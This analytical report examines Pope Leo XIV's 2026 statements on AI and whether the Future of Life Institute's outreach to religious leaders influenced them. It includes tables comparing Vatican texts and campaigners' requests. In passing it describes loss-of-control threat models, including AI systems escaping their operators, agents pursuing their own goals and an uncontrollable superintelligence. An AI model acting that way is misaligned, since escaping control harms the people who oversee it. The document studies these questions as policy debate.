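| | Leo XIV in the encyclical | AI companies, September 2026 | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen | Politics becomes able to slow "things" down | Companies develop models at a slower pace | Nobody develops superintelligence |
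| Main reason | Norms, safeguards and institutions lag behind | Safety measures lag behind | Nobody can yet show that it would be safe and controllable |
| When it would end | Not stated | When safety measures catch up | After broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |

A company that slows down still intends to reach superintelligence, and it can decide for itself when its safety measures have caught up. Under the prohibition, it would have to stop short of superintelligence until scientists and the public had agreed to it. Leo's September remarks do not commit him to either approach. He spoke two weeks after the companies' appeal, to reporters who were familiar with it, and in the published quotations he neither welcomed the slowdown nor called it inadequate.

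Campaigners can argue from Leo's statement that AI must never reach a point where it could destroy humanity. If an uncontrollable superintelligence would be that point, then nobody should build one. Experts disagree on whether it would be, and a company could fully accept the pope's aim while insisting that its guardrails will keep AI from reaching that point. Leo had just expressed doubts about a chief executive who made roughly that promise and wanted no regulation, but he had not said who should decide where that point is.

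## The Future of Life Institute's programme and the October 2026 Vatican dialogue

A month after his remarks on the plane, Leo gave a prepared speech on AI to scientists and campaigners at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had helped to organise with a pontifical academy. In October 2024, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, had spoken at a conference organised by others. Over the next two years, FLI built contacts with religious leaders, many of them outside the Catholic Church.

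### Outreach across religions

Will Jones leads the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) religious work. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* justifies this work on the grounds that about 84% of people follow a traditional religion, while a small group with very unrepresentative beliefs makes the important decisions about AI. In 2024 FLI published essays on AI by Hindu, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim writers. It also began holding meetings or joining those organised by others.

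| Date | Place | Meeting | FLI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | Cambridge | Workshop for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers | Joint organiser |
| 25–28 July 2024 | Washington | Workshop at the Museum of the Bible | Jones led it |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Vatican | Builders AI Forum | Tegmark spoke; Jones attended |
| 19–21 November 2024 | Abuja | Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders | Joint organiser |
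| 8–9 July 2025 | Nairobi | 25 African bishops and archbishops | Support; Jones led sessions |
| 12 September 2025 | Vatican | AI group of the fraternity meeting | Tegmark took part |
| 16 September 2025 | Haridwar, India | Politicians, spiritual thinkers and AI experts | Collaborated with the host |
| 3–4 November 2025 | Salt Lake City | Latter-day Saint scholars and leaders | Supported the organiser |

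FLI says that at the 2024 forum Tegmark asked the Church to show moral leadership by drawing a clear line between helpful AI tools and "the hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI". Catholic News Service had reported simply that he asked for a pause. The religious wording suits an audience that already distrusts human pride, but it also lets people agree because they find the idea of a digital god offensive, even if they don't believe that anybody might lose control of one.

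FLI also employs Brian Boyd as a liaison to religious groups in the United States. By the spring of 2026 AI companies were also reaching out to religious leaders, and Arab Times (2026) reported that Boyd saw "some aspect of PR to it". He said the industry had broken "too many things and too many people". Within a month he spoke more warmly of Anthropic, after one of its co-founders had shared a platform with the pope.

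### The evangelical letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025, about two weeks after Leo's election, two American evangelical leaders, the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter on AI. Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. They launched the letter at a conference at the Catholic University of America, where Jones moderated a panel with Moore, Tegmark and a Microsoft adviser on religious freedom. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that FLI's representatives passed the letter to journalists. It is unknown whether they also helped to write it.

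In their letter to Trump, Moore and Rodriguez said they wanted powerful tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This is very close to FLI's position, but the rest of the letter is not. They told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence" and asked him only to consider convening an ethical council. They wanted America to win the AI race, though not "at any cost". A president could use such a letter to justify either refusing to build an uncontrollable machine or building one before China did.

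FLI later held up the sentence about control as a model for other religious groups. It left out the lines about winning.

### Grants and gatherings

In early 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the programme through its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which offered non-profit groups between $30,000 and $300,000 each, and up to $1.5 million in total. Applications closed on 2 February, and FLI planned to choose the winners in May.

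Applicants had to propose red lines, meaning uses or kinds of AI they considered totally unacceptable. FLI let them choose the red lines but gave two examples, the evangelical letter and the September 2025 appeal to Leo. It wanted religious leaders "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable". It suggested that applicants consider how religions should respond to loss of control and "even our potential extinction", and also listed questions about work, religious liberty and chatbots that exploit lonely people.

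Sixteen projects won grants, and two of them are explicitly Catholic. New Polity, an American Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington to celebrate *Magnifica Humanitas* and unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI". The other Catholic project will help Catholic leaders in Europe understand AI. Another grantee, a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, plans to set its own red lines for AI and influence global rules. Many of the remaining grantees will educate clergy and congregations.

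FLI's short summaries of these projects do not mention superintelligence, extinction or a Vatican body, so the money promotes attention to AI in general more directly than support for a ban. The money also came too late to affect the encyclical, which Leo signed the month FLI was due to announce its decisions.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, is developing a course on AI for evangelical Christians and Muslims in California, with support from an earlier round of FLI grants that closed to applicants in February 2025. In June 2026, two IST staff joined a small gathering in Washington that Jones's team had convened to discuss the encyclical with computer scientists, policy experts and leaders of several faiths.

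*Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes two days of conversation about lonely clergy, how people pray and grieve, and how communities outside the Catholic Church might borrow from the encyclical or dispute it. Vish and Khan were most impressed by Leo's call for "digital sobriety", which they understood as restraint towards platforms designed to capture attention. They also criticised it for treating AI as a matter of personal choice when governments need to act as well. Their account does not discuss superintelligence, although FLI convened the group.

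FLI calls the future it wants "pro-human". It promotes the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Jones thought he saw the declaration's principles in the encyclical. In 2026 it also held a one-day assembly in Washington that built on the declaration and drew more than 650 leaders and advocates, according to FLI. The coalition is easy to join because people can call themselves pro-human out of fear for their children, their jobs or the survival of the species. A large turnout is therefore weak evidence of how many members want to stop superintelligence.

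### The meeting of 30 October 2026

The event in Rome, *The Future of AI*, was billed as a dialogue between the Vatican and "the scientific world". The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reported that FLI and the Pontifical Academy for Life co-sponsored it.

The academy, which launched the Rome Call in 2020, often works with outside partners. On the day Leo presented his encyclical, it was holding an AI conference at the Lateran Palace with a branch of the consultancy Deloitte, according to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026). Such partnerships don't imply that the academy shares its partners' opinions, so FLI's co-sponsorship is weak evidence that the academy wants to ban superintelligence.

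The participation of members of the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more significant. The Associated Press described the day as a chance for the commission to engage with experts. The dialogue put FLI's arguments before the people who coordinate the Holy See's work on AI, which no earlier channel is known to have done.

The discussion took place at the Casina Pio IV, the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, where Tegmark had spoken two years before. Zazoom's *IA dal Vaticano l'appello a regole e responsabilità umane* (2026), a summary of a Vatican News report, lists safety, control of the technology and human dignity as the discussion's main themes. Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Valérie Pisano, who has led the Montreal AI institute Mila, spoke at a small private meeting. Gary Marcus then improvised a commentary before the group went to meet the pope.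 Leo therefore seems not to have heard the talks, though he thanked his visitors for sharing their concerns and proposals.

Tegmark's published statement was milder than his request in 2024 and did not call for a pause or a ban. He quoted unnamed chief executives as predicting that "AI will be in charge, not humans", and said that the Vatican could help put AI on "a better pro-human path" through "strong moral leadership". Catholic Culture reported this as praise for the Vatican's existing leadership, but it reads at least as naturally as a request for such leadership.

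Tegmark was apparently more specific in private. Marcus told the meeting that he agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for "what the commission might put forward", presumably meaning the Vatican's own commission. Neither man has said publicly what the recommendations were, so it is impossible to tell whether Tegmark asked for a text on superintelligence, a study or something milder.

Russell was much blunter, saying that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed. Some people in the industry do say roughly this, although "a good chance" usually suggests a higher probability than the one in ten that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had given as a minimum. Russell wanted developers to turn to systems that are "guaranteed to remain under control", but nobody can yet give such a guarantee for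 the most advanced models.

Pisano questioned whether the present course is inevitable. By Marcus's account, she said people mistake one possible path for the only one. Her argument does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk, so a bishop who doubted Russell's numbers could still accept it.

Marcus agreed with Russell that the current path is "untenable" and hoped that the industry would soon recognise it. But he approached the subject as a cognitive scientist who had compared neural networks with the way children learn language. He told the meeting that intelligence has many components, including verbal, mathematical and bodily kinds. Marcus has argued for years that today's systems are unreliable and that the industry has bet too heavily on one method. Much of his criticism has been that this method will not achieve the developers' goal, whereas Russell fears what will happen if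 they succeed. Both can want a change of course, but a Vatican official listening to them would have heard quite different accounts of the danger.

Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, did not choose between them or commit the academy to anything, as is usual for an organiser. He said the meeting was valuable because it brought different perspectives together, and that scientists, institutions and the Church shared the question of how to keep AI serving people and the common good.

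### Leo's five points

Leo XIV received the group in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. He began his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), by saying that his visitors seemed to share a certain unease about how AI was developing. He said people could see which direction to take but were not doing enough to move forward. He recalled Francis's warning to the G7 about machines that choose to kill, then offered five considerations, citing paragraphs of his encyclical.

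Leo started from the idea that the future of AI is "not pre-determined", so people are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, "when necessary", rejecting its applications. This resembles Pisano's argument, but Leo cited the encyclical for it. Rejecting an application is a smaller step than the one Russell wants, which is for developers to give up a kind of system before it exists. A hospital, for example, can refuse a diagnostic tool without stopping anyone from training the model behind it. Leo then criticised those who see AI as a race, because they may forget "those who are left behind", whereas campaigners object to the race mainly because it leaves too little time for safety.

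Leo ended the point by saying that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extremely powerful one with effects that "cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". This is the sentence campaigners have most reason to quote, and its second half is a fair description of superintelligence as Tegmark and Russell imagine it. Leo gave no paragraph reference for it, although he gave one for much of the surrounding text. In the encyclical he had written that the long-term effects of new technologies are hard to judge. Here, in a prepared text rather than a reply to a journalist, he drew the practical conclusion that a lack of control counts against a system however powerful it is.

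In this sentence, Leo compared the value of two kinds of system but did not say that nobody should build the second. He spoke of uncontrolled consequences, which a system can have even when its operators can switch it off at any moment, as social media has shown. The word "adequately" leaves open who decides and by what test, and any AI company would say that its own products are reliable. The sentence also fits Marcus's views as well as Tegmark's, since a chatbot that invents court cases is unreliable but does not threaten human survival. Marcus wrote that he fully endorsed all five points.

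Leo's next point was that "machines are tools, not persons". He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". The September 2025 appeal had made almost the same case about liability. Leo took it as settled that machines are tools, whereas FLI wants AI to remain a tool and fears that developers are building autonomous agents that pursue their own goals. A court could hold a company fully liable for such an agent and still have no way to stop the agent.

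He then said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that those affecting "human life, freedom and the use of force" need effective, informed and responsible human oversight. In the English text he gave the example of a person on a "target list", which suggests an air strike. The Vatican's Italian version has "lista di soggetti sospetti", a list of suspects, which could equally be a police list. Both versions mention border control databases. Leo said that AI must be "disarmed" for this reason, and he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons".

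This was the speech's most definite request, and it shows that Leo will support banning a particular technology. FLI and Russell had campaigned for such a ban for about a decade, so on this point he gave his hosts something they wanted. Francis had also asked for the ban in 2024.

Leo's fourth consideration was that nations should share the gains from AI fairly, especially with those most in need, and that the technology should not serve only "a privileged few". Campaigners and companies could both applaud this, and it does not depend on how capable AI becomes.

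Leo described the last challenge as perhaps the most urgent. He said people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack institutions that can put them into practice, "particularly effective international institutions". He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about "the development and use of AI". The word "development" matters to campaigners because they want someone to intervene before a company finishes building a dangerous system. His call for these institutions is the closest the speech comes to the appeal's demand for a treaty with an oversight body, though he mentioned neither a treaty on AI in general nor powers of enforcement. He also wanted remedies "for any harm caused", which courts can provide to people who lose a job or a loan to a faulty algorithm but which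 would be impossible after the outcome Russell had described.

None of the five points mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction. Leo had spoken on the plane of a point at which AI could destroy humanity, and his October visitors would have welcomed hearing that again. His prepared speech was clearer about valuing control over power than his answer to the reporter, but more cautious about what might happen if control failed.

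On the same day, Leo posted the sentence about a reliable system to X, where it could reach many more people than the speech had. The press still treated the weapons as the bigger news. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, wrote that Leo's main concern was to preserve human responsibility for consequential decisions. In August, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had urged states to use the Geneva conference to move towards negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Leo could support a proposal that already had a date, a forum and diplomats assigned to it. Tegmark and Russell, in their published statements, gave him no equally definite proposal on superintelligence to endorse.

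## How far the outreach changed what popes say

Leo XIV sounded closer to the safety campaigners in the autumn of 2026 than he had in his encyclical that May. Judging whether they influenced him much requires looking at what popes and Vatican departments were writing before the campaigners arrived, and at what else was happening when Leo's language changed.

In the table below, "passive" loss of control means people hand decisions to machines, and "active" means a system escapes the people in charge of it. A plain "yes" means the pope or the Vatican department wrote or spoke about AI in their own name. The last column gives any call for a slowdown, a prohibition or new institutions, or the closest statement to one.

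| Date | Text | Names AGI or superintelligence | Warns of loss of control | Mentions human survival | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Francis, peace message | No | Passive | About technology in general | Binding treaty; new or stronger bodies |
| 14 June 2024 | Francis, address to the G7 | No | Passive; borderline active | No | Ban on machines that choose to kill |
| 28 January 2025 | Doctrinal note, *Antiqua et Nova* | Both | Active and passive, as possibilities | As a fear of some researchers | Ban on autonomous weapons |
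| January–February 2025 | Francis, messages to Davos and Paris | No | Passive | No | None |
| 17 June 2025 | Leo, message to an AI conference | No | No | No | None |
| 15 May 2026 | Leo, encyclical | No | Passive | No | Politics able to slow "things" down; independent oversight |
| 25 May 2026 | Leo, address at the launch | No | Borderline active, about weapons | No | Public control |
| July 2026 | Message for Leo, signed by Parolin | No | Passive | No | Dialogue |
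| 24 September 2026 | Leo, address to the Academy of Sciences | No | No | No | Safeguards and human oversight |
| 28 September 2026 | Leo, remarks to reporters | No | Unclear | Yes | A meeting of leaders |
| 30 October 2026 | Leo, address to AI scientists | No | Borderline active | No | Ban on autonomous weapons; effective international institutions |

The October entry was the hardest to classify. Leo XIV said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one with effects that "cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". He was talking about AI and in his own name, so the sentence meets both of those criteria. But he spoke only of a system's effects, not of whether people could still stop it. A company may be unable to predict how a homework chatbot will change a generation of pupils and still be able to switch it off. The sentence is therefore borderline, and would count as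 active if he had described a system that people cannot stop. A more generous reader could count it anyway, which would give Leo one active warning in a prepared text and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

### The words that disappeared

Two Vatican departments wrote about AGI, superintelligence and existential risk in January 2025. The encyclical, which has more authority, mentions none of these topics, and Leo's later speeches in the table do not name AGI or superintelligence either. He was most explicit about human survival in non-binding remarks on the plane. If lobbying had been working its way up through the Vatican, one would expect nearly the reverse order: loose remarks first, then a speech, and finally a named danger in an encyclical.

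Part of the explanation may be that the documents were of different kinds. In paragraph 9, *Antiqua et Nova* surveys opinion, listing people who expect superintelligence, people who fear it and people who welcome it. Drafters can include an idea in such a survey without deciding whether it is right, and here they described the possibilities as a source of fear "even if hypothetical". An encyclical is a poor place for a survey, because readers assume the pope thinks whatever he includes is important.

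Leo also set himself a rule about tone in paragraph 14, in the encyclical's introduction: "We cannot condone naïve enthusiasms, nor fuel unfounded fears". He did not say which fears he considered unfounded, and his remarks in September suggest that he did not consider the fear of extinction one of them. Still, that rule gave anyone drafting the encyclical a reason to leave out a danger that experts dispute.

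### Scoring the requests

The campaigners' five requests did not fare well.

| Request | Francis | Leo XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Name AGI as possible | Partly met: *Antiqua et Nova* calls it hypothetical | Unmet |
| Hold a scientific consultation on AGI | Unmet | Unmet: a one-day dialogue and a commission on AI in general |
| Call for a pause | Unmet | Unmet, though he partly met the weaker request for a slowdown |
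| Back a prohibition on superintelligence | Unmet | Unmet: he backs a ban on autonomous weapons |
| Back a treaty with an enforcement body | Partly met: a binding treaty, and coordinated enforcement by international organisations | Partly met: effective institutions and oversight, but no general treaty on AI |

The partial successes are weak evidence of influence, because in most cases the popes acted first. Francis asked for a binding treaty almost two years before the September 2025 appeal. Leo's wish in the encyclical to slow things down echoes a line in *Laudato Si'*, from 2015. Work on *Antiqua et Nova* had begun before Tegmark spoke in Rome, and Levin built his network only after Leo's election. The timing of Leo's call for effective institutions is better evidence of influence, since he made it at an event that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) co-sponsored. But he had already asked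 for independent oversight in the encyclical, and on treaties he has asked for less than Francis did.

Leo's remark about AI destroying humanity gets no points in this scoring, because none of the five requests was simply for a pope to say that. Campaigners may well value the remark more than a vague endorsement of oversight. Catholic politicians who worry about extinction can quote it, even though Leo attached no policy to it.

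### The September appeal and the October address

Leo's October address shares a good deal with the appeal that Tegmark, Benanti and their fellow drafters wrote to him thirteen months earlier. The last column of this table lists only Church teaching from before the appeal, because the drafters could in principle have influenced the later encyclical too.

| Subject | Appeal, September 2025 | Leo, October 2026 | Church teaching before the appeal |
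|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | AI "cannot be granted legal personhood" or rights | Granting either could obscure human responsibility | Only humans are moral agents (*Antiqua et Nova*) |
| Border control | AI must not make life-and-death decisions there | A database entry can reduce a person to data | AI might decide who gets asylum (Francis, 2023) |
| Life-and-death decisions | AI must never make them | Humans must always oversee them; ban autonomous weapons | No machine should choose to kill (Francis, 2024) |
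| Independent oversight | An institution "with enforcement powers" | Oversight and accountability, with no powers specified | Bodies to examine ethical problems; enforcement of agreements (Francis, 2023) |
| Sharing the benefits | Nobody should monopolise them | Share them fairly, above all with the neediest | The goods of the earth are meant for everyone |
| Racing | Avoid an "irresponsible race" | People who want to win may forget those left behind | Warning of an arms race (*Antiqua et Nova*) |
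| Uncontrollable systems | Prohibit them by law | Reliable systems are worth more | Control "may effectively diminish" (*Antiqua et Nova*) |
| Superintelligence | Bar it until two conditions hold | Absent | Named, with no bar (*Antiqua et Nova*) |
| General treaty on AI | Yes, and binding | Absent | Yes, and binding (Francis, 2023) |

*Fraternity in the age of AI* uses stronger language than Leo on most of the points they share. It calls for keeping AI out of life-and-death decisions altogether, while Leo asked for "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight, which would let a hospital or a court use AI as long as somebody competent stayed in charge. It rules out legal personhood for AI, while Leo warned of what legal personhood might do. The Associated Press reported Leo as saying that the urgent task was to "identify" international institutions, a word that leaves room for giving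 oversight to an existing one. In the Italian text, he says that the world needs institutions able to put ethical principles into practice, which could mean existing institutions or new ones.

Both texts mention border control, but this is weaker evidence of influence than its specificity suggests, because they raise different concerns. The drafters were worried about a machine deciding whether somebody at a border lives or dies. Leo objected to a much earlier step, when an official enters a name in a database and the person becomes a record. Francis had been closer to Leo's complaint in his 2023 peace message, where he worried that AI systems might determine a person's right to asylum.

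The wording of Leo's speech shows little sign of borrowing. It has no overlap comparable to the eleven consecutive words that the appeal shares with FLI's Statement. The closest parallels, such as "independent oversight", are stock phrases in writing about regulation.

Leo mostly cited his own work. He cited the encyclical in each of his five points and credited Francis's G7 speech for the rule about machines that kill. He gave no source for his stated preference for reliable systems over uncontrolled ones or for his warning about rights and legal personality. If campaigners influenced him, these two passages are the most likely places to find it, and both resemble clauses in the appeal.

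Of the two passages, the one on personhood is more likely to reflect the outreach. *Antiqua et Nova* states that only human beings are moral agents, but the extension of that principle to liability law came from the 2025 appeal, and Benanti repeated it that December. He could have carried the argument to Leo, or to whoever helped him write the speech. However, Leo introduced the subject by saying that "some" now propose giving AI systems rights. By then he had shared a platform with an Anthropic co-founder who described internal states in AI models that resemble joy and fear. Leo believes that machines have no inner life, so he had reason enough to respond to such claims without the appeal.

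A ban on superintelligence had no comparable precedent in Church teaching. It was the drafters' most distinctive request to Leo, so if he had included it in a speech, that would have been strong evidence that he had listened to them. He did not mention it when he spoke to an audience that included Tegmark and Russell.

### What else could explain the change

Leo's recent remark about AI destroying humanity, his preference for control over power, and his demand for international institutions all need explaining. The people who helped write his texts could explain much of this by naming those they consulted. Vatican officials have declined to do so for the encyclical, and Leo has named only broad groups, such as scientists and parents. The scientists could include safety campaigners or critics of their campaign.

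Leo's own interest accounts for most of what he says about AI. He raises the subject with all sorts of people, whereas a pope who was mainly repeating lobbyists would tend to raise it around them. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He also praised the International Institute of Administrative Sciences for its work on AI and warned against letting machines make decisions about life (Catholic Culture, *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI, warns against entrusting decisions about life*). Neither group is known to have had any part in the campaign. But Leo had been interested in AI for sixteen months before he spoke of it destroying humanity, so his interest cannot explain why he did so in September 2026.

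Advisers inside the Church were working on AI before Leo took office. Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor and member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, helped organise a two-day seminar on AI that the academy and Notre Dame's law school held at the Vatican in October 2025. Turner reports in *Pope Leo's AI Moment* that planning was already under way when the cardinals elected Leo. Carozza had concluded some years earlier that the Church "needed to catch up to the times", because its principles were too general to apply easily to technology. Carozza said it was clear that Leo meant "right from his first day" to do what the organisers hoped the Church would do.

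About fifty people attended and discussed regulation, education, work and the environment. Carozza told Turner that the organisers wanted a middle ground between a "naive celebration of techno-utopianism" and the claim that technology will drive humanity extinct. Seven months later Leo rejected both "naïve enthusiasms" and "unfounded fears". The resemblance may reflect Carozza's influence, but Church writers often place themselves between two extremes, and he may have had no hand in the encyclical. If advisers like him did shape it, that would help explain why it leaves out extinction, though not why Leo brought up extinction four months after the launch.

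Carozza also complained that there were too many statements on AI, each seeming to start from scratch, and hoped Leo would issue one with enough authority to unite them. Pressure for a major papal text therefore came from both campaigners and people inside the academies, for different reasons.

Little connects Leo's language with particular AI incidents. Good evidence would be a case that he or an aide named, ideally one in which a system had escaped its operators. At the encyclical's launch, he described prejudiced algorithms and increasingly autonomous weapons, harms he had heard about from other people. On the plane, he spoke of "what is happening already" without giving an example. He may have had recent events in mind, but his published words do not identify any.

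The AI companies' warnings fit the dates much better. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and sixteen days later, in answer to a question, Leo defended "many of the experts, specialists in AI" against the charge of spreading fake news. He had also been reading about Nvidia's chief executive that day, so he was evidently following the argument. Yet between those dates he gave two prepared speeches on AI without mentioning the companies' fears of losing control. The headline of Catholic Culture's report on the first, *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change*, quotes a phrase that would suit almost any Vatican text on AI. Both speeches may have been finished before the news broke. Even so, the companies' warnings seem to have affected Leo's answer more than his prepared speeches.

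At the launch in May, Anthropic's Christopher Olah asked for help in understanding what AI models are. The Vatican Observatory's writer, who watched the broadcast, summarised this in a blog post as a concern that AI was showing "traits of autonomous behaviors" and asked what moral norms its developers must embrace. That summary is closer to the campaigners' worry than anything Olah said about his models. It suggests that a general unease about control might spread through Catholic institutions without a campaigner being involved, although one blog post is thin evidence that it did.

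Leo most likely made the remark about humanity's survival because a journalist asked him directly whether AI might end the human race. He did not mention survival in his speech to the Academy of Sciences four days before the flight, or in his five points to the AI scientists a month after it. The journalist's question does not explain why he took the idea seriously. He had probably come to think it reasonable earlier, and nothing he has said shows who or what persuaded him.

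The remaining possible influence is the campaigners' own access. A papal text would be good evidence of that influence if it came soon after contact and made a point popes had not made before, preferably in the campaigners' recognisable wording or with an official's confirmation. The October sentence about control comes closest. It was new in that form, it agrees with what FLI wants, and FLI had helped to arrange the occasion. Leo also thanked his visitors for sharing their concerns, ideas and proposals.

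But Leo was reading a prepared speech on the same morning as their discussion, so what they said came too late to shape it, though FLI or the academy may have sent him material in advance. A speechwriter with no contact with FLI could also have written the sentence. It follows naturally from what Leo had written in May about technologies that are "not yet fully predictable", and Marcus, who doubts much of what Tegmark and Russell predict, endorsed it along with the rest of the speech.

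It is easier to show that the campaigners helped bring about the speech than that they changed what it said. Leo would probably not have given it that day if FLI and the academy had not organised the meeting. They also got members of the Vatican's AI commission to listen to Russell say that everyone might die. According to Marcus, Tegmark recommended something for the commission to put forward. If either man publishes what Tegmark recommended, readers can compare it with whatever the commission produces next. That would be a fairer test of the campaign's influence than a speech Leo had written before he met the campaigners.
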